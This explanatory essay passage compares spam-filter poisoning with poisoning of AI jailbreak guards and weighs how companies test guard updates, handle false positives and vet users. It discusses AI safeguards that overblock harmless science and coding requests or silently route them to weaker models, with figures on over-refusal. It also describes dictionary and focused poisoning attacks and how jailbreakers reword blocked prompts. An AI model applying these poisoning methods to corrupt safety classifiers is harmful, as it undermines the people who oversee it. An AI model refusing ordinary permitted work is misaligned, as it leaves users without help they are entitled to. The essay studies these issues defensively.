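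According to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, advanced spam groups have also tried to mislead Google's classifier by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". Filters that learn from free public labels are vulnerable to this because spammers can open accounts too.

### One percent of the mail

An attacker can do serious damage even when every label is correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tested. They imagined an organization that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker can choose the text of some messages but not their headers, and the organization correctly labels all of these messages as spam. The damage comes from the other words in the messages, which the filter also learns from.

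In a dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treats the words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. If users get tired of searching for lost messages, they may turn the filter off, and then all the spam gets through.

The table shows how a few messages can have such a large effect. It uses an invented collection of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, to which the attacker adds 101 messages that contain all three words. SpamBayes scores words much as Graham's filter does, but without doubling the count for legitimate mail. The table leaves out a small correction for rare words.

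| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Spam probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 | .09 | .23 |
| "plumber" | 50 | 5 | .09 | .68 |
| "Henderson" | 5 | 0 | .00 | .95 |

The filter still rates "meeting" as a fairly legitimate word, because it appeared in hundreds of legitimate training messages. The attack has much more effect on rare words such as surnames, which had been among the best signs that a message was legitimate.

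In the experiment, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 others made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. These words worked better than an English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings.

The attacker's 1% is a share of the number of messages, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. An organization that limited the length of its training messages would have been harder to attack this way.

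A focused attack tries to block one message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of the target in 60% of cases, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of its words. The customer might never notice, because other mail would arrive as usual.

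One of two defenses that Nelson and colleagues tested checks each message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with the message and another without it, compares them on 50 other messages, and repeats this five times with different mail. If the message clearly makes the filter worse, the defense discards it. This caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it required several extra rounds of training per message. It could not detect focused attacks, because the message they were meant to block had not yet arrived and could not be included in the test.

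The other defense holds back half of the training mail and uses it to reset the filter's thresholds. Under a dictionary attack, legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder. But even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the messages, the filter marked nearly all spam "unsure", a middle category that users would have had to sort themselves.

### Checking an update before release

A company that retrains its guard on new jailbreaks is also training it on data from attackers. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that rapid response pipelines are open to the same kind of corruption at a poisoning rate of 1%.

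The company can start by checking the training data. This is especially important with jailbreak proliferation, because one report can lead to a thousand training examples. Bad examples can appear without any attacker, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Staff can't read thousands of examples before an urgent release, but they can read a random sample, and a separate model can check whether the rest match their labels.

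Limiting how much of the training data can come from any one source also helps. Gmail's shared filter had some of this protection because it began blocking similar messages only after many people had complained. An AI company may get only one report of a dangerous jailbreak, and waiting for a second would leave the model vulnerable for longer. The company could act immediately on a report from a tester it knows, and give an anonymous report little weight until staff have examined it. A limit per account would do little by itself against someone with hundreds of accounts.

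Before release, the company should test the new guard on harmful and harmless prompts that it kept out of the training data. These should not all come from the same reports as the training data, or an attacker could influence the test as well. A dictionary attack would be obvious in such a test, but narrow damage is easier to miss. Suppose a corrupted update blocks every question on a subject that accounts for one in 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that a random test set of 5,000 harmless prompts contains no question on that subject is

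0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Separate test sets for many subjects would help, but only for subjects that someone thought to include. The company can also run the new guard on real traffic without letting it block anything (shadow deployment). Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system throughout December 2025. If a service receives 10 million prompts a day, about 1,000 would be on the subject in the example. Staff could find the problem by reading prompts on which the old and new guards disagree. A month is too long to wait for an urgent patch, but even a few hours of traffic would include many prompts on that subject.

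### The junk folder and the weaker model

When a spam filter flags a legitimate message by mistake, the message usually goes to a junk folder. The recipient can rescue it, which also corrects the filter, though Nelson and colleagues point out that most people rarely look there. But the message still exists, and the sender may follow up if there is no reply.

If a guard blocks a prompt, the user has no answer to recover. The user knows immediately and can reword the question, but jailbreakers also reword blocked questions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate security research. If a user of its specialized cybersecurity models sets off too many flags, OpenAI can suspend access for seven days, although the user can appeal. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, all of them can lose access.

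Some companies send blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Fable 5's blocked requests, for example, go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered this far better than a refusal. That is probably true for a student with a question about cells, which Opus 4.8 can answer well. It is much less useful to someone who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do the job.

Fallback also made it hard for outsiders to evaluate Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

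OpenAI has used fallback in its coding tool, Codex. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that Codex sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it could send all of a user's requests there, including those unrelated to security, until the user resolved the flags through OpenAI's verification program or the restriction expired.

People can work around a fallback only if they know about it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against using the model to develop advanced AI, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After users complained, the company apologized and made the safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026). In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause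 fewer false positives. Graham-Cumming had advised email providers to give spammers no feedback for a similar reason. But Fable 5 users had no equivalent of the junk folder, where email users can find messages that were filtered by mistake.

### How false positives add up

A safeguard trained to block a new attack may also block harmless requests that resemble it. Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5, for example, also blocked routine coding requests. A company spokesperson told Fortune that month that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers in response to new threats.

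A small increase in false positives matters more if every patch repeats it. In Anthropic's 2025 test of jailbreak proliferation, retraining raised the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the new guard blocked about 4.4% of the questions that the old one had allowed. If every later patch blocked the same share of the questions still allowed, the rate would reach 34% after five patches and 48% after ten.

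This calculation is pessimistic, because patches may overlap and a company can also retrain to remove false positives. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by identifying the kinds of harmless content a guard had wrongly blocked, adding them to its constitution and retraining it. False positives are also easier to learn about than secret jailbreaks, because the people affected have reason to complain. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly to find false positives.

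Fixing false positives can take longer than blocking a jailbreak. Anthropic's narrower biology guard for Fable 5 took weeks rather than days. If new jailbreaks appear often enough, overblocking could grow faster than staff can correct it. It would help to remove old patches, as SpamAssassin's developers did with rules they no longer found useful, but attackers might then return to the old jailbreaks.

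### What companies have measured

The table gives Anthropic's figures for several generations of guards.

| Guards | Measured on | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | 44% |
| Improved version of the prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without guards |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |
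| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | User sessions | Under 5% |

The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues, who built the prototype to be as hard to jailbreak as possible. Even at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a service with 10 million requests a day would block 5,000 of them, most presumably harmless.

The figure for Fable 5 looks much worse partly because it counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of setting off a guard, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one fallback. Fable 5's guards also covered far more than weapons. The number of harmless requests a guard blocks therefore depends on how broad a subject the company chooses to block, as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

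### Why everyday chat is a poor test

An average over all users can hide serious problems for a few of them. Suppose professional biology accounts for one request in 1,000, and a patch makes a guard block an additional 20% of those requests. The overall share of blocked requests would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, so the company would hardly notice a problem that was obvious to biologists.

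Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their chemical weapons guard using WildChat and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The guard had little effect on ordinary traffic, but it blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that the main model had already refused. It also wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

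Safeguards with the same refusal rate on everyday chat can differ in how often they flag harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate guard models with a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little compute. They set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

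Better classifiers should block fewer harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions than smaller ones that were equally good at stopping attacks. They concluded that the smaller classifiers did not understand the science well enough.

But some requests are ambiguous even to an expert. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Security professionals test computer systems by breaking into them with the same methods criminals use. In Anthropic's account, the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that receives only the prompt can't check either one, even with expert-level training on the subject.

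### Checking the person instead

A company can instead verify who its users are and relax the safeguards for those it trusts, much as email providers learned to judge the sender as well as the message. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for approved users.

So far, few people have benefited. When the two models came out in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organizations in the United States. According to Anthropic, its program for life scientists, developed with the US government, had just enrolled its first participants. Its program for cybersecurity professionals offered some less capable models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos later. Biology and chemistry researchers outside these programs still had to use the weaker Opus models for professional work, as Anthropic had told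 them in August.

OpenAI began with a pilot for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the pilot as based on identity and trust. By November 2026 the program had two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks that test a system's security.

Approval for Blue reduces refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Reducing refusals on that model requires Red, which individuals can't apply for. OpenAI warns that some safeguards remain even after approval for Red. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. An established security company can probably meet these conditions easily. Vetted access helps independent researchers less, since they may do the same work without an employer to vouch for them.

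Approved accounts also attract thieves, for the same reason API keys do. This may be why OpenAI requires security keys and accepts requests to its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a company approved 10,000 accounts and each had a 0.1% chance per year of theft or misuse, it could expect about ten cases a year. Monitoring might catch some early, but it would be harder than usual because the company approved these users to make requests that look dangerous.
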